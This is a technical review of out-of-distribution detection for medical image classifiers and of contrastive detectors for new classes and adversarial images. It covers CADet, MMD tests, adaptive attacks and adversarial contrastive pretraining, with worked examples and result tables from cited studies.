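A hospital's classifier may receive the wrong kind of image, or an image of a condition it was not trained on. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that photographs of the outside of the eye, or even chest X-rays, can enter a workflow meant for retinal images, and that the screening program may still output a probability of disease. Researchers have tested safeguards against both problems, mostly on images that hospitals had collected earlier. None of the studies below followed a learned OOD detector in live use over time.

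### Skin conditions too rare to learn

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), by Google researchers, presents a method for detecting skin conditions too rare to have their own class in a classifier. Hundreds of such conditions together made up about 20% of the study's cases. The cases came from 17 clinics, but the researchers assembled the test afterwards. They treated 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each as familiar and 199 rarer ones as outliers. None of the 65 rare conditions in the test appeared in training. Roy and Ren (2022) summarize the work in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?*

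Their method, hierarchical outlier detection, gives each of the 68 rare conditions in the training data its own output class. The unfamiliarity score is the total probability of these classes:

U(x) = Σ pⱼ over all rare training classes j

Suppose the network gives a picture a 30% probability of eczema and 1% for each of the 68 rare conditions. Eczema is the most likely condition, but the rare conditions add up to a score of 68%, so the guard would probably reject the picture. The training loss penalizes the network both for predicting the wrong condition and for confusing common conditions with rare ones. The usual alternative, a "reject bucket", puts all the rare conditions into a single class.

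The researchers also compared four ways of pretraining the encoder. ImageNet and BiT-L pretraining both use labelled images, but BiT-L uses a much larger collection. SimCLR and MICLe use contrastive learning, and MICLe also matches different photographs of the same patient's condition.

| Pretraining (AUROC) | Reject bucket | Hierarchical method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 77.0% | 2.3 |
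| BiT-L | 75.6% | 79.4% | 3.8 |
| SimCLR | 75.2% | 77.2% | 2.0 |
| MICLe | 76.7% | 78.8% | 2.1 |

Contrastive pretraining had no clear advantage, since MICLe was best with the reject bucket but BiT-L was best with the hierarchical method. Changing the loss raised AUROC by 2.0 to 3.8 points, while replacing ImageNet pretraining with SimCLR raised it by at most half a point. Even the best single network scored far below the near-perfect results that detectors reach on images of house numbers.

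### Weighing errors by cost

The Google researchers assigned each error a penalty to approximate its effect on users' trust. The penalty is 1 for naming the wrong condition, whether the patient has another common condition or a rare one, 0.5 for refusing to answer when the condition is common, and 0 for a correct decision. Roy and Ren report that their full system, which combined several differently trained networks, had a lower penalty than the reject bucket at every threshold.

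The best threshold depends heavily on how many patients have rare conditions. In the test, 44% of cases (937 of 2,129) were outliers, compared with about 20% in the earlier study. The table below applies the published penalties to 1,000 patients and a hypothetical classifier that correctly classifies about 80% of common cases. The lenient guard refuses 60% of rare cases and 20% of common ones, while the strict guard refuses 92% of rare cases and 60% of common ones. Both pairs of rates are plausible for a detector with an AUROC just under 80%.

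| Policy | Total penalty, 20% rare | Total penalty, 44% rare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every case | 360 | 552 |
| Lenient guard | 288 | 322 |
| Strict guard | 320 | 248 |
| Refuse every case | 400 | 280 |

With 20% rare cases, for example, the lenient guard misses 80 of the 200 rare cases, which adds 80 to the penalty. It also refuses 160 common cases, which adds another 80, and the classifier gets 128 of the remaining 640 wrong, bringing the total penalty to 288. With 44% rare cases, the strict guard has the lowest penalty, and even refusing every case gives a lower penalty than using the lenient guard. The best setting is therefore probably more lenient for a clinic that sees few rare cases than for one that sees many.

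The penalties are also simplified, as Roy and Ren acknowledge. The penalty for mistaking a dangerous cancer for a harmless mole is no higher than the penalty for confusing two mild rashes. Still, this calculation counts needless refusals and the classifier's own errors together, which AUROC cannot do.

### Why narrow training can hide an obvious difference

A classifier trained only on colon tissue often fails to flag a handwritten digit as out-of-distribution, though this should be easy. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that because every training image shows stained tissue, the features that mark an image as stained tissue don't help the network tell one class from another. Training therefore doesn't push the network to keep them.

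They formalize this with mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is 0 when the two are independent. The argument assumes that training minimizes

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where x is the picture, z its representation, y its class and β the weight given to predicting the class. Suppose the picture consists of class features and domain features (those that reveal what kind of picture it is), and the two are independent. Storing domain features in z increases the first term without improving the prediction of y. The best representation therefore contains no information about them, which Yang, Kar and colleagues call domain feature collapse.

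Real networks don't compress this completely. The paper uses Fano's inequality, which links information to the lowest achievable error rate, to argue that detection is also unreliable when only a little domain information remains. The experiments don't measure that information directly, however, and poor detection could also come from a score that uses it badly. The results for colon tissue suggest that this happens. On the same network, average FPR95 for other kinds of picture was 53.0% with MSP but only 12.5% with Mahalanobis distance, so much of the relevant information must have survived. (The abstract gives 53% as the result for handwritten digits alone, but the detailed results put that at 38.2%.)

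### A first filter with a general encoder

The proposed remedy is a two-stage filter. The first stage uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder to check whether the input is the right kind of image. It measures the input's distance to the 50th-nearest training image and rejects the input if that distance exceeds a threshold set so that 99% of training images pass. The second stage uses the classifier's own representations to detect unknown classes among the remaining images.

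Yang, Kar and colleagues tested this on 11 existing datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, leaf diseases and playing cards. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset to serve as unfamiliar pictures of the same kind. For unfamiliar pictures of other kinds, they used digits, house numbers, everyday objects, scenery, textures and chest X-rays. The table gives average FPR95 for a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on ten of the datasets. FPR95 is presumably the rate of false alarms on familiar pictures, since the scoring code comes from OpenOOD.

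| Detector | New class, same kind of picture | Different kind of picture |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 nearest neighbour alone | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Filter, then Mahalanobis | 60.0% | 11.8% |
| Filter, then nearest neighbour | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The filter followed by nearest-neighbour distance nearly solves the problem of wrong images, but the filter does almost nothing for new classes. A clinic could use it to stop a chest X-ray from reaching a tissue classifier, but would still need another method to detect an unknown disease. Supervised contrastive training did not prevent the failure either, with an FPR95 of 32.9% on other kinds of picture using nearest-neighbour distance. That loss uses only class labels, though, so the result is weak evidence about self-supervised tasks such as rotation prediction.

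The researchers left the eleventh dataset, photographs of rocks, out of the average because the filter worked badly on it. The dataset's training pictures included oddities such as a marble countertop, so the filter needed a very loose threshold to keep 99% of them. Applying the filter and then nearest-neighbour distance gave an FPR95 of 52.5% on other kinds of picture, which fell to 27.9% when the threshold kept only 98% of the training pictures. Cleaning the training data may therefore matter as much as choosing the encoder.

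*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) also uses a two-stage filter and reports 99% detection accuracy. The test set, assembled for the study, had only 50 brain scans and 50 plainly different pictures, such as photographs and X-rays. The filter raised one false alarm among the 50 scans, a rate of 2%, but this result is also compatible with a true rate of 10%. The test included no brain CT scans or damaged MRI scans, which would be harder to detect.

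### Declining to answer in pathology

In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine OOD detection with selective classification. Their system, TRUECAM, distinguishes two subtypes of lung cancer on microscope slides. It screens out unsuitable slides, then uses conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It uses labelled cases to choose a cutoff at which the set contains the true subtype for, say, 95% of patients. If both subtypes pass the cutoff for a new patient, the system leaves the case to a pathologist.

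At the 95% setting, TRUECAM abstained on about 15 patients and reduced the number of misclassified patients from 14 to fewer than 4, so about 15 human reviews prevented at least ten errors. The guarantee holds only if new patients resemble those used to set the cutoff, so the system first checks for unfamiliar slides. The original classifiers could assign a cancer subtype to slides of non-cancerous lung tissue, while TRUECAM reliably detected these slides. These tests simulated clinical use, mostly with existing collections.

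Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, tested their detector on data closer to actual use. Their classifiers identify tumours from DNA methylation (chemical marks on DNA) rather than images. They collected 33 clinical samples of tumour types missing from the training data, all of which a deployed classifier had misclassified. The detector represents each known tumour class by one direction and flags samples that align with none of them. It separated these samples from familiar ones with an AUROC of 97.6%. Because the researchers selected these failures afterwards, the result doesn't show how many false alarms the detector would cause in a laboratory's daily work.

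### False alarms and human review

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, examined the burden of false alarms more directly. They used 2,919 existing head CT studies to test a monitor for a commercial program for detecting bleeding in the brain. Five other networks analyse the same scan, and the monitor flags the case if too few of them agree with the program. The monitor measures uncertainty rather than unfamiliarity, but it needs no access to the program's internals, which vendors rarely provide.

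The monitor's value depended on how common bleeding was. When the program reported no bleeding, flagged cases gave the following results, assuming that radiologists corrected every flagged error:

| Share of patients with bleeding | False alarms | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 15% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

These shares are close to those in the hospital's emergency, inpatient and outpatient departments, so a monitor worth using in one department might waste time in another. Agreement also gave false reassurance in 138 of the program's 592 errors, where all five networks agreed with it. Most of these cases had very subtle bleeding or features that closely resembled bleeding.

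Human review can also improve the detector. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a stream of medical images in which a doctor could review 5% of cases. The program mainly selects images that score just on the familiar side of an estimated boundary. It stores representations of the reviewed images and adjusts the score of each later image according to its similarity to them. Suppose a new image has a similarity of 0.85 to a confirmed unfamiliar case and 0.60 to the closest familiar one. The program subtracts 0.85 from 0.60 to get −0.25, then subtracts another 1 because 0.85 exceeds a cutoff of 0.8. It multiplies the total of −1.25 by 0.08, so the familiarity score falls by 0.10.

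Average FPR95 over four existing datasets fell from 72.6% to 60.3%. It fell from 51.3% to 22.4% on colorectal tissue, but only from 75.7% to 73.7% on one of the skin datasets. Choosing the cases for review at random still lowered the average to 62.5%, so most of the benefit came from the labels rather than from how the program selected cases. The experiments used the datasets' own labels in place of a doctor's, so they did not test the effect of a doctor's mistakes or fatigue.

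Real reviewers may change their behaviour over time. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI program's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. The fitted acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 82% at one trust and hardly changed at the other. The study had no confirmed diagnoses, so it can't show whether the readers had become too trusting or had learned when the program was right.

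### Drift and guards in use

Luis and colleagues also tested a familiarity check on 898 earlier X-rays from one of the trusts. The program represented each X-ray using a pretrained encoder and flagged those far from the average, as measured by a form of squared Mahalanobis distance. It flagged 78, mostly because of poor positioning, medical devices or image artefacts. This count is a poor measure of how many X-rays were truly unusual, because the procedure sets its threshold near the 90th percentile of the same data and so flags nearly 10% by design. The analysis could not include the other trust's data, which the platform kept for only 30 days.

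The closest example of a guard in long-term use relies on simple rules. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 image-processing programs that together run more than 10,000 times a week. One program, which outlines blood vessels in the head and neck, often failed on scans from a new type of CT scanner. Staff then needed a median of 44 minutes per case instead of 19. The team traced the failures to large images and thin slices, and changed the routing rules to exclude scans with images larger than 512 by 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm.

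Such rules require few resources and are easy to understand, but they can fail too. Another Mayo program stopped receiving scans because someone had changed the label its routing rule relied on. The team noticed when the weekly count fell to zero. A benchmark with a fixed set of images would not reveal this kind of failure, or the effect of a new scanner.

Monitoring of this kind may still be uncommon. In the interviews reported in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a prospective study that did monitor its AI system, though the system had no influence on patients' care. The researchers set a decision threshold from earlier data and reviewed it after two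 weeks. They based the review on the share of women called back for further tests, because patients' outcomes were not yet known.

Research on driving also relies heavily on assembled data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kangaroo appearing in front of a car whose training data came from cities, and lists eight driving datasets, one synthetic and another partly so. A car can't wait for a specialist to review an image. These datasets can show whether a detector detects the kangaroo, but not how often a false alarm would make the car brake needlessly.

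These trials mostly leave out deliberate attacks. New scanners, rare diseases and badly positioned patients all cause errors, but they do not adapt to the detector as an attacker could. A filter based on DINOv2 may be an easy target because anyone can download the encoder and calculate which pixel changes would make an unsuitable image seem familiar.

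## One contrastive test for new classes and adversarial images

Most OOD detectors look for images of new classes, while most adversarial detectors look for altered images of known classes. Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tried to detect both with *CADet* (Contrastive Anomaly Detection), which uses one score from a contrastive encoder and needs no class labels or examples of either kind of image. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks* had earlier introduced a contrastive detector that needed a few attacked images for training. Trained on five pairs of clean and attacked house-number images, it was over 85% accurate.

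CADet grew out of a statistical test that compares whole sets of pictures.

### Testing whether two sets of images share a source

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test needs a function k that measures how similar two images are. If X and X′ are random images from one source, and Y and Y′ are random images from another, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)]

where E stands for the average. Suppose two images from the first source have an average similarity of 0.50, two from the second 0.52, and one from each 0.46. The result is 0.50 + 0.52 − 0.92 = 0.10. If the sources were the same, all three averages would be equal and the result would be 0.

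Finite sets rarely give exactly 0, so the test needs a threshold, which it gets by permutation. The program pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into two new sets and computes the same quantity again, many times over. If the sets share a source, the original split should look like any other. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random splits with a value at least as large) / (1 + number of random splits)

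With 4 such splits out of 500, p is 5/501, or about 1%. Without the added 1, the test could return a p-value of exactly 0 even for sets from the same source.

For k, Guille-Escuret and colleagues used the cosine similarity between representations from SimCLRv2, the successor to SimCLR, trained on ImageNet without labels. They applied the test to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that others had collected to check whether classifiers had overfitted to the original. Classifiers consistently did worse on CIFAR-10.1, and its makers suspected that the images themselves differed but couldn't show it. The table shows how often the test rejected the hypothesis of a common source at a threshold of p = 5%.

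| Images per set | Contrastive encoder | Supervised encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| 200 | 70.2% | 30.5% |
| 100 | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| 50 | 15.4% | 10.3% |

The best earlier test had reached 74.4% with 2,000 images, but without an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. The supervised encoder is a fairer comparison, and the contrastive encoder did much better than it with 200 or 500 images. With 50 images neither encoder was much use, since the test rejects about 5% of the time even when the sources are the same.

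Guille-Escuret and colleagues conclude that the two sets differ, and the results support this. They also think this difference is probably the main reason for the drop in accuracy. That doesn't follow from the test, because with enough images the test will detect differences far too small to affect a classifier.

They then tested groups of 3 to 20 ImageNet-sized images with a variant called MMD-CC (clean calibration). It takes its random splits from two sets of clean images, so the suspicious images don't affect the threshold. On images attacked with PGD, MMD-CC reached an AUROC of 70.5% with groups of three and 99.5% with groups of 20. Plain MMD scored 35.2% with groups of three, which is worse than guessing. With a supervised encoder, MMD-CC reached only 57.4% with groups of three and 85.8% with groups of 20.

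One drawback of testing groups is that someone who wants to fool a classifier may send one altered picture among many ordinary ones, whereas the experiment assumed that every picture in a suspicious group had been attacked. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) also measured how quickly an MMD test weakens as groups shrink. Their test recognized 91% of groups of 100 attacked pictures, 78% of groups of 50 and 59% of groups of 20. They argue that MMD mostly compares the averages of two sets, while attacked pictures often differ from clean ones in how widely their representations spread.

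### The score for a single image

CADet replaces the group of pictures with altered copies of one picture. The program makes 50 copies of the input by random cropping and mirroring, and the encoder turns each into a representation. The score combines two averages. The copy similarity, m_in, is the average cosine similarity between pairs of these copies. The reference similarity, m_out, is their average cosine similarity to copies of 300 clean images that the developer has set aside. The familiarity score is

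s(x) = m_in(x) + γ · m_out(x)

MMD subtracts the similarity between sets because it measures a difference, whereas CADet adds it because the average similarities within and between sets should both be lower for strange inputs. The encoder learned to match copies of ImageNet pictures, so it should match copies of other pictures less well. Strange pictures should also lie further from the clean ones.

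The weight γ keeps one average from drowning out the other. Over clean images, m_out varies much more than m_in, with variances of 0.0017 and 0.000083. CADet chooses γ so that both terms vary equally:

γ = √(Var m_in / Var m_out) = √(0.000083 / 0.0017) ≈ 0.22

This calculation uses a second set of 2,000 clean images, which is also used to compute the p-value. If 30 of the 2,000 score lower than the input, p is (30 + 1)/(2,000 + 1), or about 1.5%. Rejecting every input with a p-value below 5% therefore gives a false alarm rate of about 5%.

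(The paper's formula for m_in divides the sum over pairs by 50 × 51. The average could then never exceed 0.961, yet the paper reports 0.972 for clean images, so the divisor should probably be 50 × 49. The slip wouldn't affect detection, because γ would shrink by the same factor and the order of the scores would stay the same.)

The reference similarity is crude because it uses only the average direction of the 15,000 copies of the clean images. This follows from rescaling every representation to length 1, which makes the average similarity between two groups equal to the dot product of the groups' averages. CADet therefore measures how far the input points in the clean images' average direction. Unlike CSI and the nearest-neighbour score, it doesn't check whether the input resembles any particular clean image.

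### What each term detects

The table below gives the average of each of the two terms for each kind of picture. ImageNet-O and the iNaturalist plants are pictures of new classes, and the last three rows show ImageNet pictures under attack.

| Pictures | m_in | γ · m_out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 0.972 | 0.071 | 1.043 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.969 | 0.061 | 1.030 |
| iNaturalist | 0.967 | 0.066 | 1.033 |
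| PGD | 0.954 | 0.068 | 1.022 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.954 | 0.067 | 1.021 |
| One-step attack | 0.948 | 0.069 | 1.017 |

These differences are small, but each term also varies little across clean pictures, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. PGD lowers the copy similarity by 0.018, or about two standard deviations, and the reference similarity by only a third of one. On ImageNet-O, the reference similarity falls more, by slightly over one standard deviation, while the copy similarity falls by a third of one.

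So copy similarity detects the attacks and reference similarity detects the new classes in ImageNet-O, and a detector with only one of these terms would miss much of what the other catches. The iNaturalist plants fit this division less neatly, because both terms fall by about 0.005 for them.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues say that copy similarity drops because the attack damages the encoder's ability to match copies of the picture. This is a little surprising, because the attacker was only trying to fool a classifier. *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (2021) reports the same side effect in attacks on a classifier, which raised the contrastive loss on its features without targeting that loss.

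*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough mathematical reason. Suppose an attack moves a picture's representation by a distance of 5. Cropping or recolouring the picture weakens the attack, so it moves a copy's representation by only 2. If the two representations were close together before the attack, they must now be at least about 3 apart. The argument assumes, based on earlier work, that alterations weaken the attack. It also concerns the distance between a picture and its copies, whereas CADet compares the copies with one another. For the argument to apply to CADet, the attack must affect some copies more than others, which seems likely for random crops but is a further assumption.

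### Results on attacked images

Guille-Escuret and colleagues made adversarial examples from ImageNet validation images by attacking a pretrained ResNet-50. The PGD attack used 50 steps with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.02, or about 5/255, and the one-step attack used a larger limit of ε = 0.05. The table gives AUROC, averaged over the three attacks, for CADet and four other detectors on two encoders.

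| Detector | Tuned on attacked images? | Supervised encoder | Contrastive encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Yes | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Feature squeezing | Yes | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Yes | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | Yes | 82.2% | 89.4% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | No | 65.7% | 73.5% |
| CADet | No | 76.57% | 96.12% |

CADet did best on average, even though most competing methods were given adversarial images in advance. The most informative comparison is with the version of Hu and colleagues' method calibrated only on clean images, since developers rarely know which attack to prepare for. That version scored about 16 points lower than the tuned version on either encoder.

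The contrastively trained encoder accounts for almost 20 points of CADet's result. The same training made little difference to two other detectors: it barely changed feature squeezing and slightly hurt local intrinsic dimensionality. CADet probably gains so much because it measures the property that contrastive training optimizes.

The choice of target may also have favoured the contrastive encoder. An attack aimed at a supervised network may push all copies of a picture firmly towards the same wrong class in that network or a similar one. The copies would then still agree with one another, so copy similarity would miss the attack. A network trained differently wouldn't be pushed so consistently. Attacking the contrastive encoder directly would show how much of the 20 points comes from the choice of target.

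### Why representation length misleads under attack

CSI is less suited to detecting adversarial images because its score treats a longer representation as more familiar, and attacks typically make representations longer, according to Guille-Escuret and colleagues. For example, the horse with a similarity of 0.95 and a length of 20 has a CSI score of 19. If an attack lowers the similarity to 0.90 but raises the length to 23, the score rises to 20.7, and the attacked horse seems more familiar than the original. CADet avoids this problem because it uses cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length. CSI also doesn't compare copies of the same input with one another, as CADet does to detect attacks.

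Neither this study nor the group's next one ran CSI on attacked pictures, but a related measurement supports the argument. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) tested many detectors on new classes, attacks, computer-generated images, corruptions and pictures showing several classes at once. One detector used the length of the logit vector as a familiarity score. When PGD targeted the same ResNet-50 that supplied the logits, this score had an AUROC of 13.5%, so attacked pictures usually had longer logit vectors than clean ones. The maximum logit scored only slightly better, at 18.5%. PGD pushes up the logit of a wrong class, which raises both scores and makes attacked pictures look familiar. Under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, vector length had an AUROC of 70.2%, so it isn't misleading under every attack.

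### Mixed results on new classes

CADet was much less impressive at detecting new classes. The comparison uses AUROC and includes ViM, a detector that combines the logits with a residual score.

| Detector and encoder | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, supervised | 88.58% | 56.13% |
| Mahalanobis distance, supervised | 89.48% | 80.15% |
| ViM, supervised | 89.26% | 81.02% |
| CADet, supervised | 95.28% | 70.73% |
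| CADet, contrastive | 83.42% | 82.29% |

On iNaturalist's plant images, the contrastive version of CADet did worse than MSP. With the supervised encoder, CADet did better on these images than every other detector in the study but lost almost 12 points on ImageNet-O. A developer therefore has to choose between the supervised encoder, which detects plant images better, and the contrastive encoder, which is better for attacks and ImageNet-O. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that the contrastive encoder relies heavily on backgrounds because they help it match two crops of the same picture. Many ImageNet pictures also have natural backgrounds, so the plant images would look familiar. The researchers suggest altering backgrounds during training but did not try it.

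ViM scored higher than CADet on ImageNet-O with the same contrastive encoder, reaching 85.11%, although it used labels to train an output layer. CADet still had the highest average across both datasets for that encoder, at 82.86% against 79.80% for the runner-up.

### Attacks that took no account of CADet

The 96.12% comes from attacks that target a separate classifier and ignore CADet. That is a realistic test of an attacker who has copied or guessed the classifier but doesn't know about the detector. An adaptive attack on CADet also looks feasible, because every part of the score is differentiable and averaging over many random crops gives a usable gradient. On average, the attacker would have to raise the copy similarity of a PGD image from 0.954 back to 0.972.

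The sensitivity of contrastive encoders may even help an attacker who targets the encoder itself. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found that self-supervised contrastive models lost a larger share of their accuracy under attack than supervised ones. If small changes to an image easily move the encoder's representations, CADet can detect an attack meant for another network, but an attacker who targets the encoder can also move those representations in a direction that helps the attack.

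There seems to be no published test of CADet against an adaptive attack. The 2023 benchmark comes closer than the original test, since it applied copy similarity to the attacked networks themselves. To save computation, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues used only five copies, left out the reference similarity and took ordinary supervised classifiers as encoders. Average AUROC on attacked pictures was 62.4% with a ResNet-50 and 67.1% with a vision transformer. When PGD targeted the same ResNet-50, AUROC fell to 45.4%, slightly worse than guessing. This fits the idea that a network can give the copies the same wrong answer. The attack wasn't designed to evade the detector, and the changes were larger than in the original PGD test (ε = 0.05), which would not normally make detection harder. But the benchmark used a reduced version of CADet without its contrastive encoder, so the result is weak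 evidence about the full method.

In the same benchmark, low copy similarity was not specific to attacks. On severely blurred pictures, the ResNet-50 version reached 96.2%, far higher than on any attack. A guard based on copy similarity would therefore reject many blurred photographs that nobody had tampered with, so a rejection would not be reliable evidence of an attack. New classes caused the opposite mistake with the vision transformer. Its AUROC on the iNaturalist plants was only 8.3%, because copies of an unfamiliar plant were usually more alike than copies of a familiar object. This is a further reason to keep the reference similarity.

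The closest thing to an adaptive test of the idea comes from He and colleagues. Their detector, BEYOND, also makes 50 altered copies of an image and compares their representations in a self-supervised encoder. It adds a count of how many copies receive the class that the classifier gave the original. Against PGD attacks that ignored the detector, BEYOND reached an AUROC of 99.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.3% on ImageNet, similar to CADet's results.

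He and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. With ε = 16/255, an adaptive attack could get past either check on its own, including the one based on similarity. Using both checks made the attack harder, because a small change tends to leave some copies with the original label, while a large one tends to make their representations less similar. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean pictures, the combined system's robust accuracy against an attack designed to evade detectors was 88.4% with ε = 0.01 but 13.8% with ε = 8/255. CADet is unlikely to hold up better, since similarity between copies is half of BEYOND and the only part of CADet that responds strongly to attacks.

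A comparison by Zhou and colleagues supports this. They attacked a different single-image detector, which perturbs each input and measures the response, with a Carlini–Wagner attack that took the detector into account. The detector caught none of the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Their own test, which compares batches of 50 pictures, still flagged 44.8% of attacked batches. Detectors that work on single images are more practical than those that need groups, but they may also be easier to evade.

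### Computing cost and a single architecture

With 50 copies, each picture requires 50 passes through the encoder as well as the classifier's own pass. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that using fewer copies might not hurt performance much. The five-copy version in the benchmark took about five times as long as an ordinary prediction, which would probably be acceptable in a hospital but might be too slow for a car. Calibration took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor and is needed only once for each kind of familiar data. Training the encoder took the most computation, with 800 passes through ImageNet on eight processors.

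Because training a contrastive encoder takes so much computation, the study tested only one, a ResNet-50. Guille-Escuret and colleagues write that CADet's performance with this encoder is insufficient for real-world use, and they leave open how it would work with larger networks. Much larger self-supervised encoders are now freely available, so repeating the experiment would no longer require training one. DINOv3 would be an obvious candidate for detecting new classes, given how well simple scores work on it. A new test on adversarial images would need to include an attacker who has downloaded the same encoder.

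## Self-supervised training against adversarial attack

CADet can at best reject an attacked image, but self-supervised training might also help a classifier label it correctly. In 2019, adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points, and in 2020 two research groups added adversarial attacks to contrastive learning. Starting adversarial training from their encoders can work better than starting from random weights, especially when few images are labeled. When all the images are labeled, the gains on standard networks are at most a few points, and extra training images help more.

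### An attack that needs no labels

Adversarial training, in the notation used earlier, is a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

E is the average over the training data, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any colour value. Both the attack and the training need labels, because L measures the error on the true class.

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, removed the labels by replacing L with the contrastive loss ℓ. Their method is called RoCL, for robust contrastive learning. If t and t′ are two random alterations, such as crops and colour changes, the problem becomes

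min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(t(x) + δ, t′(x); θ) ]

The attack no longer tries to turn a horse into a frog. It tries to stop the encoder from recognizing that two copies show the same picture. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program makes two altered copies of each picture, as in SimCLR.
2. It perturbs one copy, within ε, to increase the contrastive loss.
3. It treats the perturbed copy and both unperturbed copies as matches, and copies of other pictures as negatives.
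4. It updates the encoder to lower the loss, with an extra term for the perturbed copy.

In the earlier batch of a horse and a truck, the matching copy of the horse had a share of 72% and the loss was 0.32. Suppose the attack lowers the similarity between the two horse copies from 0.8 to 0.2, and raises the similarities to the truck copies from 0.1 and −0.2 to 0.5 and 0.1. The matching copy's share then falls to 27%, and the loss rises to 1.29. Training pulls the perturbed horse back towards the other copies of the horse.

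The encoder still doesn't predict classes, so Kim and colleagues froze it and used labels to train a linear classifier on its representations. They also tried fine-tuning, in which they continued training the whole network with labels and adversarial examples. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, under PGD with ε = 8/255.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
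|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| SimCLR, then a linear classifier | 91.3% | 0.6% |
| Supervised adversarial training | 81.6% | 44.5% |
| TRADES | 77.0% | 48.0% |
| RoCL, then a linear classifier | 83.7% | 40.3% |
| RoCL, then a linear classifier trained on attacked pictures | 80.4% | 47.7% |
| RoCL, then adversarial fine-tuning | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| RoCL, then fine-tuning with TRADES | 84.6% | 43.9% |

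Contrastive training alone gives almost no protection against changes of this size, as the SimCLR row shows. Some studies find ordinary self-supervised encoders harder to fool than supervised ones. *Adversarial robustness of self supervised learning features* (Mehlman and Narayanan, 2025) reports this for contrastive features. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) generally finds the same on ImageNet, but the advantage narrows considerably after fine-tuning. The 2022 study found the opposite for contrastive models. At ε = 8/255, both types of network score close to zero without adversarial training, so the disagreement matters little there.

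RoCL's 40.3% is impressive for an encoder trained without labels, but the results after fine-tuning are less convincing. Kim and colleagues write that their fine-tuned networks are more robust than networks trained from scratch, but with ResNet-18 they were less robust for both adversarial training and TRADES. With the larger ResNet-50, RoCL raised the adversarial training result from 46.8% to 50.6% and lowered the TRADES result from 53.5% to 45.7%. Keeping the contrastive loss during adversarial fine-tuning worked better, giving 49.7% with ResNet-18 and 52.4% with ResNet-50.

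*Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (2022) raises a more basic doubt about whether an encoder that withstands attacks on the contrastive loss will also withstand attacks on a later task. RoCL's results suggest that much of the protection carries over. But training only the final linear layer on attacked images added 7.4 points with ResNet-18, so the classifier's robustness doesn't depend on the encoder alone.

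### Robust accuracy after fine-tuning

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) provide the clearer evidence for pretraining in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. They compared three ways of adding perturbations to SimCLR: perturbing both copies of a picture, perturbing only one, or using a clean pair and a perturbed pair side by side. The third worked best. It makes two altered copies of each picture, perturbs both to make them hard to match, and adds the contrastive loss on the perturbed pair to the loss on the clean pair.

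Clean and perturbed images produce activations with different averages and spreads. Networks such as ResNet-18 rescale their activations using these statistics, a step called batch normalization. Jiang and colleagues' method, adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), therefore keeps separate statistics for clean and perturbed pairs but uses the same weights for both everywhere else in the network.

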